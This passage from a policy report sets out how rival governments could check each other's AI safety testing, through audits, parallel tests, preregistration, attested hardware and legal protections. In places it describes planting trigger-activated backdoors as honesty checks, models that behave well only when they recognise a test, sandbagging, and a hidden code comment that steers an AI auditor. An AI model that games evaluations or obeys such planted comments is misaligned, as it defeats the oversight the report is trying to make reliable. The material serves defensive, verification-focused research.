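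Numbering the notices makes it harder to hide an incident by staying silent. Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel working, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also call for a habit of talking. Each side could use these exchanges to send a numbered message every month, even if only to report no qualifying incidents. An official who wanted to hide an incident would then have to sign a false statement, which is riskier than doing nothing, especially if the other side might already have found the agent in its own networks.

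None of this informs the public. Both governments might prefer to keep the water utility's problems secret, one to avoid blame for the agent and the other to avoid questions about its passwords. They could agree to publish the number, date and type of each notice after 90 days, which would reveal nothing an attacker could use. Residents would still not learn whose pumps had failed, but journalists would know that an incident had occurred and could ask about it.

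## Testing independence by comparing results and records

When incident notices are numbered, the recipient can tell if one is missing. Outsiders who can't enter a government laboratory may still be able to check its evaluations in similar ways, by reading its test questions, repeating some of its tests and counting its reports. These checks need no special hardware, but a determined government can defeat each of them.

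### Auditing the test questions

In an item audit, people outside the testing body read its questions one by one and record what each question protects. At least two people should code every question separately, because their disagreements show which questions are ambiguous. Coding the 31 risks in China's generative AI standard, for example, left three in doubt. The auditors then compare the result with the body's stated purpose and its earlier questions to detect interference in what the body tests.

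An audit can also find questions that are faulty for innocent reasons. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an international test of chatbots in ten languages. Canada's AI safety institute found that some prompts meant to represent malicious use were not valid examples of it under Canadian law. One concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. A model could have lost marks for helping with that request, even though it was legal.

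A testing body that keeps its questions secret can still let auditors read a random sample. If 5% of a bank of 2,000 questions are political, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen questions has less than a 1% chance of missing all the political ones, since 0.95^100 is about 0.006.

A government could defeat the audit by showing auditors one question bank and using another, or by keeping the same questions and changing how testers mark the answers. Auditors therefore also need the marking instructions and a statement of what the test is for. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, wrote that CAISI must "define, and publish, what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with".

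Outsiders can sometimes supply test questions. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that lets them submit test sets and see how leading models perform on them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The programme starts with models that interpret images, in subjects such as genomics and public safety. If NIST extended it to dangerous capabilities, critics could submit questions about dangers they thought the official tests had left out. But NIST would still run the tests, so critics would have to trust its scores.

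### Two testers, the same models

In parallel testing, two bodies with opposed interests test the same models and publish their scores separately. Each has a reason to expose what the other would prefer to hide, so comparing the scores can reveal bias in the methods or findings.

To illustrate home bias, suppose evaluator A gives models from its own country an average score of 82 and foreign models 70, while evaluator B gives the same two groups 75 and 74. A's scores differ by 12 points and B's by 1, so A favors its own country's models by 11 points more than B does. That figure would still be 11 if B marked every model five points lower, so general strictness can't explain it.

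The 11-point difference shows that A and B treat the two groups differently, but not which evaluator is biased. A may be scoring its home models too generously, or B may be scoring them too harshly. A's tests may also focus on skills at which those models are better. If an evaluator from a country with no models in the comparison also put A's home models about 12 points ahead, B's scores would look more suspicious than A's.

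CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that such a gap is easy to mistake for national bias. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat the Chinese model 81% to 74% on a public software engineering benchmark and 78% to 44% on PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built. Bias against DeepSeek in PortBench's design is a poor explanation for the wider gap, because the American model GPT-5.4 mini fell about as far, from 73% on the public benchmark to 41% on PortBench.

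CAISI also found a widening gap between American and Chinese models, but an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports the difference and suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The difference is weak evidence of an agenda, though CAISI may have one, because the two organisations measure abilities and combine the results differently.

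Scores published by an interested party can also prove accurate when someone else checks them. The research organisation Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a published score of 86.4% and scored 84.8% in Epoch's test, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 had a published score of 71.1% and scored 70.7%. Both differences were well within the margin of error.

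A government can prevent parallel testing by denying the rival body access to a model. This is easiest before release, when a dangerous flaw matters most. Developers could reduce the problem by admitting several evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks companies to do this and to encourage evaluators to share how their conclusions differ.

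Chinese and American testers already have plenty to compare for released models, since each side tests the other's models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) relays an observation that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations are converging with American ones. Liu and colleagues describe a test in which a model has to find errors in a biological laboratory procedure. American testers could repeat this test on the same models.

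### The joint testing exercises

Governments have tested models together, but only with other friendly governments. The international network of AI institutes does not include China. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

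The network has published reports on three joint exercises. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported on the pilot, Vij and colleagues describe the second exercise, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, cover the latest, on AI agents. The two later reports list the same nine participants, which do not include the United States.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | What they tested | Languages | Disagreement |
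|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | One model's mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual ability | 14, in a test only the US institute ran | Institutes' scores differed by up to 6.5 points in mathematics and 9.4 in reading |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with repeat runs by Australia and Japan | Two models' handling of privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | 10 | An AI judge and human markers disagreed on up to 18.9% of answers, depending on the language |
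| July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; the UK, EU and Australia for hacking | AI agents | 9, for fraud and data leaks | Two AI judges disagreed with human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and language |

The pilot is the most useful example for judging discrepancies, because three governments with no obvious reason to cheat ran the same tests on the same model. In mathematics, Singapore first measured the model's score at 89.9%, while the United States measured 96.4%. The institutes exchanged code and output logs and found that they had extracted answers from the model's text differently and set different limits on the text's length. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%.

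The reading comprehension scores differed because of the instructions. The US institute spent extra time refining detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and got 82.7. The British institute used basic instructions and got 73.3. Singapore added four worked examples to basic instructions and got 77.5.

There were fewer independent measurements than participants. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that the leaders of every exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agents, but Singapore ran them. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. Either way, an institute can do little to check another institute's results if it can't rerun the test.

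### How far scores move without a political motive

Many evaluators now use an AI model as a judge to mark other models' answers. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge 12 differently worded sets of marking instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judge marked six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the wording, it classed 13.3% to 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful, but only 3.2% to 5.2% of GPT-4.1's.

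Such differences can look like home bias. DeepSeek's harmful rate was 10.1 points above GPT-4.1's with one of Zhang's wordings and 32.3 points above with another. If a Chinese institute had used the first wording and an American institute the second, the home-bias formula would give about 22 points, twice the gap between evaluators A and B, even if neither institute had a political motive.

Still, DeepSeek V3 came out worst with all 12 wordings, so a large difference between models can remain when the judge's instructions change. Changing the wording moved the overall harmful rate by 39.6 points for copyright but only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests, although few answers to those were harmful. Zhang had no human markings to show which wording was most accurate.

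Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras also tested software that splits a task among several calls to a model. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, this software lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a finding that subtle changes in prompt formatting moved the accuracy of an older model, Llama 2, by up to 76 points.

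Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that testing a system made up of several agents introduces many more sources of variance. The hacking tests that Seah and colleagues describe are more encouraging, because changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. The choice of benchmark mattered most. But on one benchmark, each model had mixed results on about half the tasks, solving them on some of its ten attempts and failing on others. Two honest testers who tried each task once could therefore disagree about many of them.

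Testers should therefore do what the pilot teams did and exchange settings and logs before anyone alleges bias. A gap in favour of home models is much stronger evidence of bias if it remains when both bodies use the same settings. Refusing to share settings or logs is also suspicious, though logs that contain dangerous answers may have to go only to a small group of cleared experts.

### When agreement proves little

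Rival governments can both gain from not reporting the same flaw. Suppose two of them discover that a widely used model will leak its users' files, and both want to exploit this for spying. Neither discloses the flaw, so an outsider sees clean reports from both.

Two clean reports are much weaker evidence that a model is safe if both governments would probably stay silent about a serious flaw. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has such a flaw, and that an honest evaluator misses a real flaw one time in ten and never raises a false alarm. If two honest evaluators make independent mistakes, both will miss a real flaw one time in a hundred, so two clean reports reduce the chance of a flaw to about 1%. But if the two governments would both stay silent about a real flaw nine times in ten, the same reports reduce it only to about 47% (0.9 ÷ 1.9).

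Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. Seah and colleagues found that AI judges tended to be more lenient than human markers, so institutes that used the same judge might all report inflated scores. If a Chinese laboratory confirmed an American report of a serious flaw in an American model, that would be far more persuasive than two reports that found nothing.

### Planting flaws

Outsiders can also test an evaluator by giving it a model with a flaw they planted. A trusted group trains a harmless defect into a downloadable model, such as a tendency to reveal a dummy password when a certain phrase appears. It submits the model under an ordinary name, then checks whether the flaw appears in the evaluator's report. Some forensic laboratories similarly slip mock evidence into their analysts' normal casework.

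Suppose an honest evaluator catches each planted flaw with probability 0.9. It would miss three out of three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Three misses would therefore be strong evidence that something was wrong, but that figure holds only if the misses are independent. If all three flaws were of a type that the evaluator's software can't detect, even an honest evaluator would miss them all.

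Three misses could also mean either that the evaluator was incompetent or that it had suppressed its findings. To find out which, the group could plant ten flaws in models presented as foreign and ten equally hard to find in models presented as domestic. If the evaluator reported nine of the foreign flaws and two of the domestic ones, incompetence would be a poor explanation, because chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to the domestic models about three times in a thousand.

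The government can defeat this check if it learns which models are doctored, because the evaluator can then report every planted flaw and withhold real ones. The people who plant the flaws therefore need to be few and outside the government's control. Secret submissions could also waste testers' time or cause a false alarm. It would be fairer if the evaluator agreed in advance to receive some doctored models during the year, without knowing which. For unreleased models, outsiders would need the developer's help, and a developer that wanted good relations with the government might warn it.

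### Registering tests before running them

A testing body registers a test by depositing a dated plan with someone outside the government's control. The plan should state the models, questions, settings, marking rules, pass mark and reporting date. Outsiders can later compare the report with the plan to find unexplained changes.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) applied preregistration to future models. Its researchers registered their protocol on 25 March 2026, including the data, 11 configurations and rules for excluding answers. They then used it on six models released later, starting with xAI's Grok 4.20. They couldn't have chosen settings to suit those models, which did not exist when they registered the protocol. A government institute could similarly register one hacking test each January and use it on every major model released that year,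 foreign or domestic.

The plan must also cover the analysis. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audited its own ranking of eight model variants and found results that depended on undocumented choices, such as how long to wait before classing a slow model as unavailable. An official could use such a time limit to exclude an embarrassing domestic model without altering any of its answers.

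Testers can still correct mistakes after registering a study. Gringras realised after registration that one set of questions didn't measure a safety property. Gringras then added a different benchmark in a registered addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison. Readers can see the change and decide whether the reason for it is convincing.

Registering test plans in advance is still rare, and Gringras calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The network's pilot teams discussed registration as a way to clarify methods before testing, but AI publications don't require it, according to *Reproducibility* (2025). The paper adds that registration can make projects longer and more stressful. Newer reporting standards encourage it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question about whether a publicly verifiable plan existed before the developers finished building the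 test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives full credit only if a report states whether the testers registered in advance how they would interpret the results. It accepts registration with a credible third party, which suits tests too dangerous to describe in public.

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* points out that silence after registration can reveal dangerous information. If an institute registers a test of whether a model can design a pathogen and then publishes nothing, readers may guess that the model can. The institute could avoid this by publishing the same short completion notice after every such test.

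A government can get around registration by writing a vague plan, or by running the test in secret and registering it only if it likes the result. Cryptographic commitments can prove that nobody changed a plan after a certain date, but not that nobody ran the test before then. Registering tests before the models exist prevents these secret early runs.

### Comparing plans with reports

In a publication audit, outsiders list the tests a body planned or completed and match them to its published reports. They can fill gaps in the list using the body's accounts, its agreements with developers and the developers' documents. They then look for a pattern in the tests that have no published report.

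Without a list of tests, they can only look for unusually long gaps between reports. Suppose a body that has averaged one report every six weeks publishes none for five months. At its usual rate, it would have published about 3.6 reports in that time (nearly 22 weeks). If reports arrive at random, the probability of none is e^−3.6, or about 3%.

That 3% is easy to overinterpret. Evaluators often publish in bursts after new models come out, which makes long gaps more likely. If reports always came in pairs, one would expect only 1.8 pairs in five months, and the chance of none would be about 16%. A gap found by searching old records is also weaker evidence, because three years of reports at the same average rate have roughly an even chance of containing at least one five-month gap. The calculation is more convincing when a separate event sets the start of the period, as the reported instruction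 to CAISI to stop publishing did in June 2026.

If auditors only count reports, a government can withhold important ones and publish trivial ones instead. Auditors should therefore check whether each report covers the model and danger named in its plan, and how late it was. They will still miss a test that the government neither registered nor reported, unless the developer or someone on the testing staff reveals it.

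## Proving with cryptography and hardware that a test was run as agreed

A registered plan shows what a testing body intended to do. It doesn't show that the body ran that test on the right model and published the number it got. A government that distrusts the testers would want proof of four facts:

1. The testers used the agreed test.
2. The model they tested is the one the developer deployed.
3. The published result is the one they obtained.
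4. Neither the test questions nor the model's weights leaked.

Proving that a test was run as agreed is difficult because both the model and the test may need to stay secret. The model's weights are valuable, and a test question about pathogens can teach its reader something. Without the need for secrecy, the developer could give the rival government a copy of the model and let it run the test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, describes an ideal scheme as one that shows one party that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets.

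### Four tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, or to work back from the hash to the file. A testing body can therefore publish the hash of its question bank in January and show the bank to an inspector in June. If the inspector computes the same hash, the questions have not changed since January.

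Publishing a hash in this way is called a commitment. If the file's contents are predictable, a rival may be able to work them out from the hash. For example, if the file contains only a pass mark from 1% to 100%, the rival can hash all 100 possibilities and see which one matches. The testers prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before they hash it.

An append-only log is a list in which each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes such a log for changes to a language model. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41, and correcting entry 41 creates the same mismatch with entry 42. Anyone who saved the latest hash can detect the change. The log's operator could still show different lists to different people, so readers need to compare the hashes they have saved.

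A trusted execution environment is secure hardware that encrypts the data a processor is working on, using keys that the machine's owner doesn't have. When it starts, the hardware hashes the software it loaded and signs the hash with a secret key tied to the manufacturer. Someone in another country can check the signature and compare the hash with the hash of the program they expected. This check is called remote attestation. The program can also hash the model and questions it receives and include those hashes in the signed result.

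A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than on a hardware manufacturer. A language model produces an answer through a long series of calculations, and software can write each one as an equation linking the weights, the question and the answer. The developer has to convince a checker, without revealing the weights, that every equation holds. To do this, the proof system combines the equations into a single claim that two polynomials are equal.

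Two different polynomials of degree d or less can agree at no more than d points. Suppose d is 10 million, and the checker picks a point at random from 10^70 possible numbers. If the polynomials differ, the probability that they agree at that point is at most 10^7/10^70, or 10^−63. The developer has to commit to the polynomials before learning the point, and random masking stops the checker from working out the weights.

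| Tool | Agreed test | Deployed model | Published result | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Reveals a later change to the questions, but not whether anyone used them | Allows a comparison of two copies if someone trustworthy hashed both | No proof | Conceals the file, but doesn't protect other copies |
| Append-only log | Fixes the order of commitments | Fixes when the developer committed to a model | Reveals a later change to the entry | No protection |
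| Attested hardware | Proves it | Proves it if the deployed copy also runs in attested hardware | Proves it | Protects weights and questions |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proves it | Proves it if the developer also proves answers given after release | Proves it | Protects the weights, but the developer sees the questions |

The entries for attested hardware assume that nobody has broken it. A zero-knowledge proof can't hide the questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them to produce the proof.

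### A test between two rival states

Suppose a developer in State A wants to sell a model in State B, and both governments want to know whether it helps people make pathogens. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for a developer, an auditor and a regulator, and the protocol below adapts it to this case.

1. Each government writes 200 questions, adds a random number to each and logs the hashes. Inspectors from the other side then choose 20 at random to read, which lets them look for political questions. They have to trust that the other 180 are similar.

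2. Engineers from both governments and the developer read the source code of the testing program. It puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and releases only two numbers, the count of dangerous answers to each government's questions. They log the program's hash and the pass mark. Everyone has to trust that the engineers didn't miss a flaw and that the program marks answers accurately.

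3. The developer logs a hash of everything it will deploy, including the weights, the model's standing instructions and its filters. If the hash covered only the weights, the developer could change the filters after the test. At this point the governments have only the developer's word that it will deploy this version.

4. A machine loads the program into secure hardware and sends all three parties an attestation. Each checks it, then sends its file encrypted with a key that only the program can unlock. The program stops if a file doesn't match its logged hash. The parties have to trust the chip's maker, and trust that nobody has broken the chip.

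5. The program runs the test, signs the two counts together with the hashes of the model, questions and code, and adds them to the log. The machine then erases its memory. This step needs no new trust beyond what the parties have already placed in the chip and the program.

6. After release, the developer runs the model in secure hardware and attaches an attestation to each answer. Officials from State B open ordinary accounts and check that the model's hash is the one in the log. They have to trust that the developer isn't serving a different model to other customers without attestations.

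The small output protects the developer because two counts from 0 to 200 carry only about 15 bits of information, while the weights of a large model take up hundreds of billions of bits or more. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add that the program can let a tester question a model without reading individual weights.

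Developers update their models often, and every new version would need a new test. Someone also has to keep the list of approved versions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) warns of a conflict of interest if the agency using the AI keeps the list. Here, each government could keep its own list, and customers in either country could reject any version that isn't on both.

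### Prototypes and their costs

Schnabl and colleagues tested their protocol on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using Amazon's secure hardware and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The secure version produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs these models, produced 202 tokens per second and cost $0.12 per 100,000. Generating 100,000 tokens would therefore take about 15 hours in the secure version and eight minutes on the GPU.

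That makes the secure version about 48 times as expensive. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches its price for an ordinary processor without the security features. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected secure GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times.

Memory limits also forced them to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge and the full version scored 58.9%, though their context sizes also differed. Their protocol lets a developer deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one. The hardware proves that one came from the other, but not that they are equally dangerous. Compression might remove enough of a model's skill with pathogens for it to pass a safety test that the full model would fail.

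Newer hardware makes this compromise less necessary. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described secure GPU computing as limited to one chip at a time. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, reported running a 229-billion-parameter model securely on several chips. Security reduced the model's output per second by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight, though poor configurations reduced it by 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they measured only how much the security slows the model, without testing whether it works. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also reports low overhead, under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one.

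According to Baker and colleagues, the UK government's AISI has used secure hardware in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software.

Such hardware works well for a fixed list of questions, but some evaluations need an inspector who can follow up on what they find. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes putting an AI auditor inside secure hardware to examine private code, answer yes-or-no questions about it and produce a signed transcript. A dishonest developer could hide a comment in the code telling the auditor to give a favourable answer. The transcript would contain the comment, but someone would have to check the transcript to find it.

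Zero-knowledge proofs require far more computing resources. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, produced proofs for several small models. The largest language model they list, a version of nanoGPT, had only 250,000 parameters. Each proof for that model took about 46 minutes to produce and required a 219-gigabyte key, though checking it took under three seconds.

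A proof in this system covers one token. Proving a test with 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take a single machine almost nine years, even for a model tens of thousands of times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. Many machines could share the work, and newer methods are more efficient. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), recent systems can prove a whole generated answer at once, and another type of proof can certify how well a trained model performs on inputs that an auditor chose. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product. It estimates that proofs for the most advanced models would cost orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable.

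Proving only a sample of answers takes less computation than proving all of them. South and colleagues suggest letting the developer answer immediately and prove the answer later if someone challenges it. If a developer secretly uses a different model for 1% of its answers and an auditor challenges 300 answers at random, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. But sampling doesn't reduce the computation each proof takes, so secure hardware is the only practical choice for large models at present.

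### Who made the chip, and who can break it

Anyone who relies on secure hardware also relies on its manufacturer, which for the systems above is Amazon, Intel or Nvidia. The US government could in principle order an American company to sign a false attestation, and a Chinese official would have no way to tell. An American official would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

One answer is for the parties to run the test on chips from both countries. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced secure computing features. Suppose each country's chip has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. Forging matching results requires control of both chips, and the chance that both are compromised is 1%. But one compromised chip is enough to leak the weights, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 19%. As Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge,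 using several makers makes the result more trustworthy but also puts secrets at greater risk. If the results disagree, the parties also have to work out whether one chip is reporting a false result or the two round numbers differently.

As an alternative that relies less on the manufacturer, Baker and colleagues describe a computing room that both sides guard. The government doing the checking supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the result. The developer's side controls the doors, cables and radio signals, so it can ensure that only the agreed result leaves. This requires trust in the guards, who could be bribed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole data centre's computers and the outside world, which also avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust.

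Secure hardware has a poor record against determined attackers. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing, and others interfere with the processor's memory. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated leading companies' protections. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies.

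Attestation helps once a flaw is known, because it identifies the version of the software that controls the chip, so the parties can refuse a vulnerable version. But a software update often can't repair a flaw in the chip itself. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The problem is more manageable for a single evaluation, because four such chips would cost $120,000 and inspectors could watch them throughout the test. Proving that the deployed model is the tested one is harder, because it involves every chip that serves customers.

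### Models that recognise a test

All four facts can be true of a model that behaves well only when tested. A developer might train a model to give harmless answers to anything that looks like a test question, or the model might learn to do this without anyone intending it. In both cases, the tested and deployed models have identical hashes.

If the test questions are secret, the developer can't train the model on those exact ones. Testers can also make them resemble ordinary requests, so the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. Inspectors could use secure hardware to examine the training data and code for signs that the developer taught the model to underperform. Baker and colleagues include training records among the things a government might verify. These measures make cheating harder, but an attestation can't show why a model gave a harmless answer.

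### From one test to an international agreement

The developer in the two-state protocol chose which model to submit and might have a more dangerous one running elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the verification of an international agreement into two parts. Governments have to check that others' declared uses of AI computing power follow the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weaker check.

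They propose six largely independent ways of checking:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data moving between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, since they need no new technology. The technical methods need much more research before they could resist a determined state. The proposals concern activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so a small secret project could escape most of them.

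In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues examined five families of possible agreements and found workable approaches even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. However, detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political challenges, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary. The US-China dialogue has not yet settled what an incident notice should contain, so inspections of data centres seem far off.

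*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people could misuse verification methods and that research on these methods could help others evade them. A chip that blocks unapproved work, for example, could let one government shut down another's AI systems. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### What a valid proof leaves out

South and colleagues write that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A company could use these tools to prove that its chatbot had passed the tests in China's generative AI standard, but if the company's question bank left out chemical weapons, the proof would not cover them. Two governments negotiating a test can also agree to leave out a danger that neither wants to discuss.

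Secret trial runs can defeat this protocol, just as they can defeat registration. State A's institute could try the pathogen questions on an ordinary computer, get a bad result and propose a test on phishing emails instead. State B could then check every hash and signature in the log and find nothing wrong.

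## Placing evaluation outside the government of the day

State A's institute could suppress its bad pathogen result because it answered only to State A's government. A law or a treaty can change whom an institute answers to, but cryptography can't. A legislature might protect the testers by statute or assign the testing to private auditors. Several governments might entrust the testing to an international body.

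### Two American bills

No statute establishes CAISI, so the Commerce Secretary could rename it and change its mission in 2025. The AI Security and Innovation Act would make such changes harder. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the centre's director to evaluate American models and those of "foreign adversaries", meaning China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The director would also take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

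Officials could still do most of what they did to CAISI in 2026. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director for no fixed term, and the text has no rule on dismissal, so another director could lose the job after four days. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to, so an order to stop publishing wouldn't clearly break the law. The annual report to Congress would have to cover the centre's budget and goals, but not which tests it ran. The centre would also need developers' consent to publish information they had supplied. It is unclear from the text whether this includes flaws that the centre's own testers find in a model a developer has lent them.

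The bill lets the centre share information with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries. American testers might therefore hesitate to exchange logs with a Chinese laboratory after the two got different scores. CAISI might also find it harder to help staff the incident channel with China, as Karson and Koh suggested.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call (2026), compared with at most $10 million for 2026. Congress would still have to approve the money each year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, withdrew an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, and Transformer reports that a House rule on spending had capped the amount at $20 million. The law would expire five years after enactment, so a future majority could end it by not renewing it.

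Transformer expects a statute to help insulate CAISI from political influence. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to send the full House a bill that would protect the centre's existence and general duties, but not its director or its reports. The bill doesn't appear to have gone further.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan (2026), proposed a better-funded and more powerful centre. It would authorise $100 million a year for three years and let the centre charge fees to large developers and auditors, which it could spend without another vote in Congress. The centre would set the fees by regulation, so a developer couldn't withhold them after a bad report. But the Commerce Secretary would again appoint the director for no fixed term, and this law would expire after three years.

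The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced on 23 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive, but the full text was still unpublished at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Keeping state audit laws would help independence because they can produce findings that the president doesn't control. If only the federal government can require audits, one administration can weaken them all.

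*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump could veto a bill that reduced his control over AI testing. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

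### The president's power to dismiss

Congress used to protect the heads of some agencies by allowing the president to dismiss them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) by six votes to three, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president, who must be free to dismiss them. The Court found that the FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

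The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal, in a decision that *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls narrow. The Court left open whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom a department head appoints, and both bills would have the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director.

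A testing institute might fall outside the ruling. The Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". A centre that tests a model under a voluntary agreement and publishes the score is arguably not acting against private parties. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), though his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve.

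If that argument holds, Congress can protect a weak testing body more easily than a strong one. The AI Security and Innovation Act gives its centre no regulatory power, so a clause protecting the director might survive in court. The same clause would probably fail in the Great American draft, because that centre would make rules and license auditors, though neither bill includes such a clause.

The engineers who run the tests may also be exposed. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor asked what would happen to civil servants who exercise some executive power, and the majority didn't answer.

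Congress could place the testers under its own control instead. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already works this way. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss them. AI testers there would be outside the White House's control, but they would depend on congressional leaders for money, and intelligence agencies might be slow to share secrets with them.

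Congress can also regulate how agencies do their work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind. A law could require CAISI to deposit its test plans in advance and announce every completed test within 30 days. The president could still dismiss a director who obeyed, but the next director would have the same duties. Such a law would probably be the strongest protection now available in the United States, if it also gave someone the right to sue when the centre missed a deadline.

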